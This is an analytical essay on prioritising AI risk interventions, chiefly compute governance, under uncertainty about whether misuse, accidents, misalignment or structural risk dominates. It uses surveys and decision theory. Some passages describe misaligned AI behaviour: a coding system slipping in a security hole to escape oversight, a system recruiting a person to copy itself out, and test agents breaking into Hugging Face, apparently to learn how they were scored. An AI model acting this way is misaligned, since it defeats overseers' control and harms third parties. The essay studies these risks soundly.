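# Preferring AI risk interventions that hold up under uncertainty about the dominant risk source

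## Four sources of AI risk and the argument for broad measures

Researchers and officials who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about what would cause one. Some expect terrorists, criminals or hostile states to turn AI systems into weapons. Others worry about AI systems that fail in critical places, or that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Still others think the main danger is competition between companies and between states, which can push them into reckless choices that none of them wanted. The disagreement matters because money, staff and political attention are limited, and each view suggests a different response.

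One way to proceed without settling the dispute is to give extra weight to interventions that would help whichever diagnosis is right. Compute governance is a prominent candidate. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI systems. Compute governance uses control or knowledge of this computing power to observe, steer or restrict AI development and use.

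### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk

A risk source is the main kind of cause an AI catastrophe would have. One source is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately causes harm with an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.

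An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or that people built or operated badly. In another DeepMind example, an AI agent runs a power grid without the information that one transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and earns a reward each time its code goes into use. It acquires the goal of getting code into use, which during training looks just like the goal of writing good code. Once the developers trust the system and check it less, it slips in a security hole that lets it release more code without oversight.

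Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and relations among many actors, with no single actor at fault. The main example in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to track, even a state with purely defensive aims could fear losing that ability and would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. War could follow even if every AI system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

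The boundary between accident and structural risk depends partly on blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, first author on the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

### Where the scheme came from, and how others redraw it

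Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. They objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system misbehaved. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse asks how to change a malicious individual's motives or access, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents asks for more careful engineers and more reliable systems. Both assume that a change in one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for the many situations where that assumption is wrong. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

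They also argued that structural causes often lie behind what looks like an accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. But better vision software would not have helped. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. An oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors, and the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

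In the 2019 scheme, an accident is any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, which includes misalignment. Shah and colleagues split that category into "misalignment", where the system knows, in a deliberately loose sense, that its developer did not intend the harm, and "mistakes", where it does not know this. Misuse and structural risks bring the total to four areas, which they say can overlap and do not cover every risk.

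Other authors divide AI risks differently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat competitive races and badly run organisations as separate categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for an international group of governments, uses three categories, one of which includes both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat accidents and races as amplifiers of every other risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two pathways to extinction, one through accidents or misuse and the other through misaligned goals.

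| Scheme | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Part of accidents | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risks | Rogue AIs | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistakes | Misalignment | Structural risks |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | An amplifier | Misalignment | Systemic risks, with races as an amplifier |
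| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

These differences affect any argument that counts how many sources a measure addresses. The same work to make systems behave more predictably addresses one source in the 2019 scheme and two in DeepMind's.

Some dangers also fall between the categories. DeepMind's definition of misuse requires a user who acts against the developer's intent, so a developer seizing power with an obedient AI system would count as neither misuse nor misalignment. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard misuse by a system's own designers as the most straightforward scenario. It is safer to define "misuse" to cover any person or group, including developers.

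### A reason to doubt that one measure can serve all four

Shah and colleagues chose their four areas so that the risks within each would have similar remedies. If they drew the lines well, few remedies should work across all four, and their own plan fits that expectation. It focuses on misuse and misalignment, and leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely. It also leaves out structural risks, which often need "a bespoke approach" for each risk, along with new norms or institutions that an AI developer is poorly placed to create.

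The separation is not complete. According to the paper, much of its technical work should matter for structural risks too, since a regulator can demand more of AI models once developers can train them to follow loosely worded rules. Monitoring and access restrictions also appear in the plans for both misuse and misalignment. The developer monitors its customers and limits what they can access to prevent misuse, but to guard against misalignment it monitors the AI system itself, much as a security team would watch an employee it did not trust. A government that funds monitoring would therefore still have to decide which kind to fund.

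More recently, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar point about policy. The paper argues that loss of control differs substantially from misuse by outsiders because it arises inside the system, although a system out of control could also enable the kinds of attacks that misuse policy tries to prevent. It recommends separate analytical frameworks for the two and warns that lines of work may compete for scarce resources.

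This doubt is strongest for engineering, where a technique has to fit a particular way of failing. Compute governance acts at an earlier stage and is among the norms and institutions that Shah and colleagues say a developer cannot easily supply. Their paper gives a reason to ask for proof that a measure is broad, but leaves open whether a government could provide that proof.

### The argument

A source of AI risk is dominant if it contributes most of the expected harm. A framing is a view of AI risk that treats one source as dominant and judges remedies by how well they address that source.

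1. Nobody knows which risk source dominates.
2. Some interventions reduce risk under several framings.
3. Under such uncertainty, breadth across framings earns an intervention extra weight.
4. Compute governance has that breadth.

So compute governance deserves extra weight, though it does not necessarily rank first. An intervention of the kind described in premise 2 is a broad measure, and one aimed at a single source is a narrow measure. A narrow measure that was cheap and very effective could still be the better choice.

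The state of the evidence and disagreement among experts both support premise 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence base uneven. Harms from AI-generated media and from software vulnerabilities have solid empirical support, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A count of documented harms would therefore favour the sources that have already had time to do damage, so it is a poor guide to which sources will do the most harm in future.

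Grey and Segerie, however, expect most real cases to combine several causes, and Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. If a catastrophe needs two causes at once, a narrow measure that removes either one prevents it. Narrow measures may therefore protect against more kinds of risk than they target, which would reduce the advantage of measures designed to be broad.

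The closest published support for Premise 2 comes from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who argue that work against misalignment may increase the danger of misuse. The techniques that align an AI system with its operators' wishes also make it controllable, and nobody could use a very powerful system for a coup or a dictatorship without controlling it. They therefore look for "uniform improvements", measures that lower one of these risks without raising the other. Their candidates in governance include less racing between developers, mandatory risk assessments by outside parties, and clearer liability for harm. Less racing is the clearest example, since a developer in a hurry neglects precautions of every kind. They also name measures that may not qualify, such as more public funding for alignment research or the release of powerful models for anyone to download.

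Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a "defeasible but substantive reason" to put more weight on social and governance measures than on narrow technical ones. This is close to premise 3, but they compare only misuse and misalignment, and their reason is that governance measures seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other. That reason would hold even for someone who knew which risk was larger, as long as both were serious. Uncertainty about the dominant source does not by itself support broad measures, because one can also respond to it by spreading effort over many narrow measures. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the research field, recommends something similar, a "balanced portfolio of efforts" that gives each category of risk due attention. Which response is better depends on the rule one uses for decisions under uncertainty.

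The main source for premise 4 is Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and that governments can use them to see what developers are doing, influence who builds what, and enforce rules. These capacities reduce harm only if governments use them well, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that design details could determine whether a compute policy does more good than harm.

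### Three meanings of "serves several framings"

The argument works only if breadth means the same thing in every premise, but the phrase "serves several framings" has at least three meanings. $\Delta_s(m)$ denotes the change in expected harm that measure $m$ would cause if framing $s$ were correct, so negative values are improvements.

- Benefit: the measure reduces harm under each framing, so $\Delta_s(m) < 0$ for every $s$.
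- Harmlessness: the measure makes nothing worse under any framing, so $\Delta_s(m) \le 0$ for every $s$.
- Endorsement: for every $s$, the people who hold framing $s$ support the measure.

A beneficial measure is harmless, but so is a measure that does nothing, which is not worth funding. The uniform improvements of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung meet an intermediate standard, since they help under one framing and do no harm under the other. Premise 3 requires roughly this, namely that a measure reduces harm under several framings and does not backfire (worsen the risk) under the rest. If a measure backfires under one framing, uncertainty about the dominant source becomes a reason for caution about it.

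Endorsement is a fact about people's attitudes. It can matter a great deal, because widely supported measures are more likely to become law and to survive a change of government. But this argument rests on political feasibility, and it would apply just as well if everyone knew which source of risk dominated.

People who worry about different AI risks can all endorse a measure even if it brings no benefit. Suppose a legislature plans to require a licence for any training run that uses more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and consults four advisers, who all vote for the rule for different reasons. The first fears misuse and expects the rule to limit how many people have powerful models. The second worries about accidents and expects inspectors to check the engineering. The third fears misalignment and wants an authority that can halt a dangerous run. The fourth fears concentrated power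 and hopes the rule will restrain the largest companies.

The licensing rule could still have mixed effects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and how developers can build comparable models below a threshold by training them on the outputs of stronger ones. Sastry and colleagues add that small specialised models may have dangerous capabilities. Someone who wanted to design a pathogen with such a model would not need a licence, so the rule might do little against the misuse the first adviser had in mind.

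Licensing could backfire under the structural framing. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues warn that licences may raise barriers to competition and centralise power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a related danger with controls built into chips. If one vendor or country owns the mechanism, it may entrench the companies that already lead. The adviser who wanted to restrain those companies would then have voted for a measure that protects them. All four advisers supported the same text, but each had a different kind of licensing office in mind.

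Something similar happens among real supporters of compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* favours compute as a policy lever, but reports that its nineteen authors "vary significantly" in their views of which of its illustrative mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. One would spread AI development more widely across countries, and another would have countries collaborate on a single megaproject.

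## How uncertain experts are about the dominant source

Most surveys about AI catastrophe focus on how likely it is. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked what would cause it, so their results bear directly on the premise that nobody knows which risk source dominates. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another outcome that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, and to estimate the probability of several explanations.

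### What the 2020 survey found

The questionnaire contained five scenarios:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and humanity loses control once the systems are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
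- War: developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: one or more actors deliberately cause the catastrophe with AI, outside a war of that kind.

A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Yet few respondents thought the scenarios were about equally likely. Of all respondents, 64% gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 51% gave at least two scenarios 5% or less. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or higher.

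Medians can be similar even when people disagree sharply. Suppose five researchers consider five scenarios, and each gives 60% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other four. Every scenario then receives one estimate of 60% and four of 10%, so every median is 10%, although no two researchers agree on the main danger. The one high estimate raises each mean to 20%. The real results are skewed in the same way, with means of 15% to 18% for the five named scenarios.

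Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also calculated the average distance between individual estimates and the group's mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. The respondents were therefore roughly one third to two thirds of the way to complete polarisation.

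Disagreement between people is different from uncertainty within one person. The five researchers in the example disagree, but each has one scenario she thinks is clearly the most likely, and she could reasonably spend her own money on a narrow measure against it. If all five instead gave every scenario 20%, they would agree, but none of them would know which scenario to prepare for. Uncertainty within one person supports premise 1 directly. Disagreement supports it less directly, because a researcher who thinks her colleagues are as well informed as she is has a reason to trust her own estimate less. Disagreement also leaves a government that consults all five with no obvious person to believe.

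The 2020 respondents were uncertain as well as divided. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). The median doesn't show whether the respondents with the most extreme estimates were equally unsure.

The similar medians also depend on how the questionnaire divided the risks. Three of the five scenarios are forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%, which is the threshold for a dominant source. A critic of premise 1 could fairly say that misalignment was the leading candidate in 2020, but these specialists were split on whether it outweighed everything else combined.

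There are several reasons for caution about these numbers. The respondents had chosen careers in AI safety and governance, so they probably took unusual scenarios more seriously than other AI researchers did. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a shortened version of the results and wrote that they would do many things differently another time. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full version, describes a slight tendency for people to worry most about their own field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, and those in technical work about failures to give AI systems the right goals. The difference was roughly 10% against 15%, so a panel with a different mix of professions could have ranked the scenarios differently.

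The survey is also six years old, and opinions in this field change. By 2020, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field.

### Newer evidence

None of the newer studies described here repeats the 2020 question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They gave estimates for a future in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards ("business as usual") and for one in which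 they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

The table gives five of the results. The second column matches the risks to the four sources, which Saeri and colleagues did not use as their main categories.

| Risk | Closest source | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
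| Power centralisation | Structural risk | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural risk | 16.6% | 7% |

No source stands out, and the statistical margins are wide enough that the first row's range (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the last row's (12.0% to 21.6%). Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so the rows come from partly different groups, with 34 to 163 raters per risk. When Saeri and colleagues let all the experts choose three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of them.

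These figures are separate probabilities, not shares of a single catastrophe, so they can't replace those from 2020. The same disaster could count as a cyberattack, a case of misalignment and a result of competition. The threshold is also far lower than extinction. The last column does add estimates that assume pragmatic efforts, which the 2020 survey could not provide. Under those efforts, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the estimate for power centralisation fell much less. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies, but which source dominates still depends partly on what governments do about the others.

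In a February 2026 poll taken before a summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees said whether the field should put more or less money and effort into each problem. Of these, 43 wanted more for preventing people from seizing power with AI. On average, the attendees wanted slightly less for misaligned AI takeover, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more. These answers are weak evidence about the dominant source because the poll didn't ask about likelihood, and a person can think misalignment is the largest danger and still think it already gets enough attention.

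*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, suggests where the differences come from. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it behaves badly, while others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Field did not ask anyone to weigh the four sources, but someone who expects AI to remain a tool has little reason to fear misalignment and will look for danger in its users or in the economy around it. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was unethical corporations, and another stressed slow structural harms such as rising inequality.

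Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the size of each camp in the wider profession is uncertain. The clusters are consistent with findings from outside the safety field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises a wider survey of AI researchers in which only 3% named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse. No topic dominated. These researchers were considering harms of every size, so their answers are weak evidence about catastrophe in particular, but they do show how much the ranking depends on who is asked.

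Together, the surveys support premise 1 as a claim about expert opinion. They do not show that the sources are equally dangerous, and someone with good reasons to think one source dominates need not abandon that view because a survey is inconclusive.

### When one event fits several categories

Part of the uncertainty comes from overlap between the risk categories. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to count misuse during an AI-related war as war, because it would otherwise have fit two categories. Saeri and colleagues note that "dangerous capabilities" can do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and weapons.

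The automation of AI research is just as hard to assign to a single source of risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named this automation among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees' most frequent concerns were that it would concentrate power and that progress would speed up in secret. Both are structural concerns, but fast, secret progress would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a misaligned system.

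A real incident shows the difficulty more clearly. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in that August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

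People who think mainly about accidents would point to the test environment's failure to contain the agents. Those who worry about misalignment would emphasize that the agents pursued an aim their developers had not intended. Under DeepMind's definitions, whether this was a "mistake" or "misalignment" would depend on whether the agents knew, in the loose sense described earlier, that OpenAI did not want it.

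The break-in counts as misuse only if a person meant to cause the harm. Someone focused on misuse would still see it as a warning, because a criminal with similar agents could order a similar attack. Someone focused on structural causes would ask whether competition had pushed the company to test powerful agents before it could contain them. That question is about the company's incentives, so evidence about the agents' behaviour cannot answer it.

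Each diagnosis suggests its own remedy: stronger isolation, different training, tighter access control, or common rules for testing. A developer with enough resources could adopt all of them. The incident did not cause a catastrophe and can't be used to estimate how likely each source is to cause one. But it does show that premise 1 is ambiguous. Investigators may establish everything that happened and still disagree about which cause was the main one. In that case, "nobody knows the dominant source" means that the question has no single answer, even with more evidence.

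Some survey respondents who gave different percentages may have expected the same chain of events but assigned it to different categories. Their disagreement would then be smaller than it looks, and they might readily agree on a measure that interrupted that chain.

### Research and capacity as alternatives to broad measures

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded from their results that researchers should study how likely the different scenarios are, not that people should favour broad measures. They suggested working out the neglected scenarios in more detail and searching for new ones, since "other" had received the highest median and most of what respondents described under that heading had never appeared in public.

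This response is attractive because, if narrow measures work much better than broad ones when aimed at the right source, finding that source would be very useful. Some of the underlying questions can also be tested. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge. Researchers can look for such drives in laboratory tests, and governments can require developers to report incidents in which they appear. The evidence would gradually favour one view or the other.

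It is doubtful that research can settle the matter in time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that the persistent disagreement might reflect how hard progress would be, though they thought people had made too little effort to tell. Newer evidence somewhat supports the pessimistic reading. Experts in the Delphi study could revise their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons, but they still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that misalignment and power centralisation have no historical record from which to calculate a rate.

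Field tried a more direct intervention, giving each participant either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions hardly changed, and he found no clear difference between the texts. He suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, since only 21% of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. If he is right, longer study could reduce the disagreement. But knowing the term was only weakly correlated with worrying about catastrophe, and a correlation can't show whether knowledge causes concern or concerned people read more.

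Research into the dominant source is useful only if the answer could change a decision. If a government would adopt the same broad measure whatever the researchers found, it has no reason to wait for their findings. It would have a reason to wait if the measure was expensive, hard to reverse or likely to backfire under one of the framings.

In 2020, Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the article that added structural risk to the older categories, instead proposed building general capacity first. He distinguished three pictures of advanced AI: a single superintelligent agent, an "ecology" of many interacting systems, and a general-purpose technology like electricity. Someone who believed only in the first would concentrate on technical safety and on the few groups most likely to build such an agent. Dafoe thought all three pictures had value and nobody could yet tell which dynamics would matter most,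 so he recommended a broad and diverse portfolio of work.

His portfolio was largely an investment in people. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from training experts, giving them credibility and connecting them with one another, rather than from its written results. Those experts can then advise decision-makers when a specific problem arises.

Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need some form of control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have planned for, including bargains between the United States and the Soviet Union and the personalities of the officials. Dafoe predicted that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years in advance,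 would almost certainly fail too. Writing it would still be worthwhile because of what the planners would learn.

Capacity has an advantage over a fixed policy, since experts can change their advice when the evidence changes. According to the organisers of the February 2026 summit, attendees still broadly agreed that being ready for several futures mattered more than predicting the right one. But expert advice reduces risk only when someone acts on it, and Dafoe was writing about decisions he thought could be many years away. In the Delphi study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Those estimates may well be too high, because people who volunteer for such studies tend to be worried already. Even if the chances were much lower, spending years on preparation alone would be risky.

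Specialists may tend to worry most about their own field, as the 2020 respondents did to a small degree. If so, an institution's hiring decisions will influence which dangers it notices. Dafoe warned that people who give some weight to every area find it harder to set priorities than those who can dismiss most of them, and he did not claim that capacity would remove the need to choose.

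## When breadth earns extra weight and when it does not

According to Premise 3, broad measures deserve extra weight when the dominant source of risk is uncertain. "Extra" can mean two things here. If a funder has judged every proposal by its effect on misuse alone, she has undervalued any measure that also prevents accidents, and hardly anyone would dispute that she should raise her estimate. The more ambitious claim is that a broad measure deserves extra weight even after she has counted all its effects. That claim needs its own argument, and whether a good one exists depends on how people should decide when they don't trust their probabilities.

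### What expected value already counts

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Let $p_s$ be the probability that source $s$ dominates, and $A_s(m)$ the harm that measure $m$ averts if it does. ($A_s(m)$ is the earlier $\Delta_s(m)$ with the sign reversed, so positive values are now improvements.) Then

$$EV(m) = \sum_s p_s \, A_s(m).$$

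A measure that helps under all four framings adds four positive terms to this sum, while a strictly narrow one adds only one, so the formula already counts breadth in full. If a ministry then raised the score of every broad measure by half, it would count the same benefits twice and would sometimes pick a broad measure that, by the ministry's own figures, averts less harm than a narrower one.

Some good reasons for preferring broad measures should be counted within the sum. If a broad law has a 90% chance of passing and a narrow one 60%, the ministry should multiply each law's benefits by its chance. Neglect should be counted there too. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies underinvest in preparing for failures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever prepares. If that is right, the next pound spent on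 preparation should achieve more than usual, so $A_s(m)$ should be higher. Neglect doesn't justify a further bonus for breadth, and funders can neglect narrow measures too.

### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks each of the four sources has a 0.25 probability of being dominant. It can spend its whole safety budget on either a broad measure that averts 4 units of harm whichever source dominates, or one of four narrow measures, each of which averts 20 units if the source it targets dominates and none otherwise. The numbers are invented, and they assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad whatever its source.

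The broad measure has an expected value of 4. Each of the four narrow measures has an expected value of 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the government does better in expectation by picking any of the four.

A cautious government might instead compare worst cases, and by that standard the broad measure is better. It averts at least 4 units, while a narrow measure averts nothing if it targets the wrong source.

The government could also look at regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have achieved under the same source. The broad measure has a regret of 16 units whichever source dominates, because it always falls that far short of the right narrow measure. A narrow measure has no regret if the government guessed correctly and a regret of 20 if it guessed wrong. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose the broad measure.

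The expected-value verdict also reverses if the narrow effect is below 16, because a quarter of any smaller number is less than 4. A government that relied on a forecast of 20 when the true effect was 15 would choose wrongly, and forecasts for untested safety measures could easily be off by that much.

Whatever the probabilities of the four sources, at least one narrow measure has a higher expected value than the broad one. This is because a narrow measure beats the broad one whenever its own source has a probability above 0.2, and four probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.25. However, the government may not know which narrow measure is better.

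The example also understates the value of narrow measures because it gives them no effect outside their own source. They can have such an effect when a catastrophe needs two causes at once. Suppose each narrow measure averted 2 units under each of the other three sources. Its expected value would rise to 6.5 and its worst case to 2. The broad measure would still have the better worst case, but by a smaller margin.

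### Splitting the budget over narrow measures

So far the government could buy only one measure. Suppose instead that it can divide its budget and that returns are proportional, so a quarter of the budget buys a quarter of the effect. If it spends a quarter on each narrow measure, it averts 5 units whichever source dominates, 1 more than the broad measure. The split is therefore better than the broad measure on expected value, worst case and regret.

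This would hold with other effect sizes too. With four equally likely sources, the expected value of a narrow measure is a quarter of its full effect, and the split guarantees the same amount. The split therefore beats the broad measure exactly when a narrow measure has the higher expected value, which in this example means a narrow effect above 16. Once the government can split its budget, it doesn't have to choose between caution and expected value. Caution is a reason to cover every source, but a set of specialised measures can do that as well as a single broad one can.

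Assuming proportional returns may understate the case for splitting, because the first spending on a problem often achieves the most. If a quarter of the budget bought half of a narrow measure's effect, the split would avert 10 units under every source.

Fixed costs have the opposite effect. An inspectorate needs legal powers, trained staff and perhaps a laboratory before it inspects anything. Suppose each narrow measure costs a tenth of the budget to set up, and its effect grows in proportion to spending beyond that, reaching 20 units for the full budget. A narrow measure given a quarter of the budget then averts only about 3.3 units, and the broad measure averts more whichever source dominates. The two approaches break even when each narrow measure costs just over 6% of the budget to set up. If the set-up cost is a quarter of the budget or more, the split achieves nothing.

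Political opportunities can be just as hard to divide. If a parliament will pass only one AI bill in the next five years, it can't split that opportunity among four narrow bills. It could put four narrow chapters into one bill, but that bill would then count as a broad measure. The important contrast is between one mechanism that serves every framing and several specialised ones. A single mechanism has an advantage when lawmakers will accept only one or when each new mechanism is expensive to set up.

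A small foundation may be unable to fund four measures, but it isn't the only funder. Suppose four foundations each have the budget in the example. If all four choose the broad measure and returns stay proportional, together they avert 16 units under every source. If each chooses a different narrow measure, they avert 20. Each foundation's caution about its own spending would then make the combined result worse. The foundations would have to coordinate, because if all four chose the same narrow measure, they would avert 80 units under one source and none under the others.

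### When the broad measure backfires

Suppose the broad measure still averts 4 units of harm under misuse, accident and misalignment but causes 6 units if structural risk dominates. A licensing rule that protected the largest companies from competition could have this pattern. The broad measure's expected value then falls from 4 to 1.5, and its worst case falls to −6. Its largest regret rises to 26, because the narrow measure aimed at structural risk would have averted 20.

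| Option | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad measure | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| One narrow measure | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Budget split over four narrow measures | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Broad measure that backfires | 1.5 | −6 | 26 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The backfiring measure is still better than nothing in expectation, but only if the probability that structural risk dominates is below 0.4. It is worse than nothing by the other two standards, so the rules that favoured the broad measure now count most heavily against it. A government that adopts the measure out of caution therefore has to be confident that it causes no serious harm under any framing.

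The government could offset some of the harm by dividing its budget. If it spends a third on the narrow measure against structural risk and the rest on the backfiring one, and both effects scale with spending, it averts about 2.7 units whichever risk source dominates. This avoids a net harm but is still worse than the four-way split. It also can't work if the harm comes from a law that is either in force or not.

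### Judging a measure by its lowest expected value

Looking only at the worst case is a crude form of caution, because it ignores probabilities altogether. Maximin expected utility is a more refined rule. A decision-maker who can't settle on one assignment of probabilities keeps a set of them, $C$. She works out the expected value of each option under every assignment in the set and judges the option by the lowest figure:

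$$V(m) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p_s \, A_s(m).$$

The general theory uses utilities instead of units of harm. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) identified the conditions on a person's preferences under which she behaves as if she followed this rule.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from the first urn must think black is less than 50% likely in the second. The same reasoning makes red less than 50% likely, but the two probabilities must add up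 to 100%. Their rule, which judges each bet by its lowest expected value, does fit these preferences. For a person who takes every mixture seriously, that value is $0 for any bet on the second urn and $50 for a bet on the first.

Choosing a risk source to work on is like betting on the second urn. If the government takes every assignment of probabilities seriously, the rule gives the broad measure 4 and a narrow one 0, the same as in the worst case. If it can rule some assignments out, a narrow measure scores higher once the government is confident that the source it targets has a probability above 20%. For example, a government that treated 25%, half the median estimate in the 2020 survey, as the lowest credible figure for misalignment would value the narrow measure against it at 5 and the broad measure at 4. Deep uncertainty about three of the sources is therefore not enough to favour breadth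 if people can agree on a lower bound above 20% for the fourth.

One of the theory's conditions, uncertainty aversion, says that if a person is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. This allows for hedging, and the mixture can be a lottery. Suppose the parliament that will pass only one bill rolls a fair four-sided die to choose among the four narrow bills. Whichever source dominates, the chosen bill has a one-in-four chance of targeting it, so the lottery has an expected value of 5 under every source. Oddly, the rule therefore ranks the lottery above passing the broad bill.

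Few parliaments would agree to choose a bill by rolling a die, because after the roll the parliament holds a narrow bill with a worst case of 0, and under the same rule it should drop that bill and pass the broad one. So when a parliament can pass only one bill, the rule supports the broad one only if the parliament judges the bill it ends up with and gives no credit to the lottery that selected it. That seems reasonable to me in practice, but it is an additional assumption.

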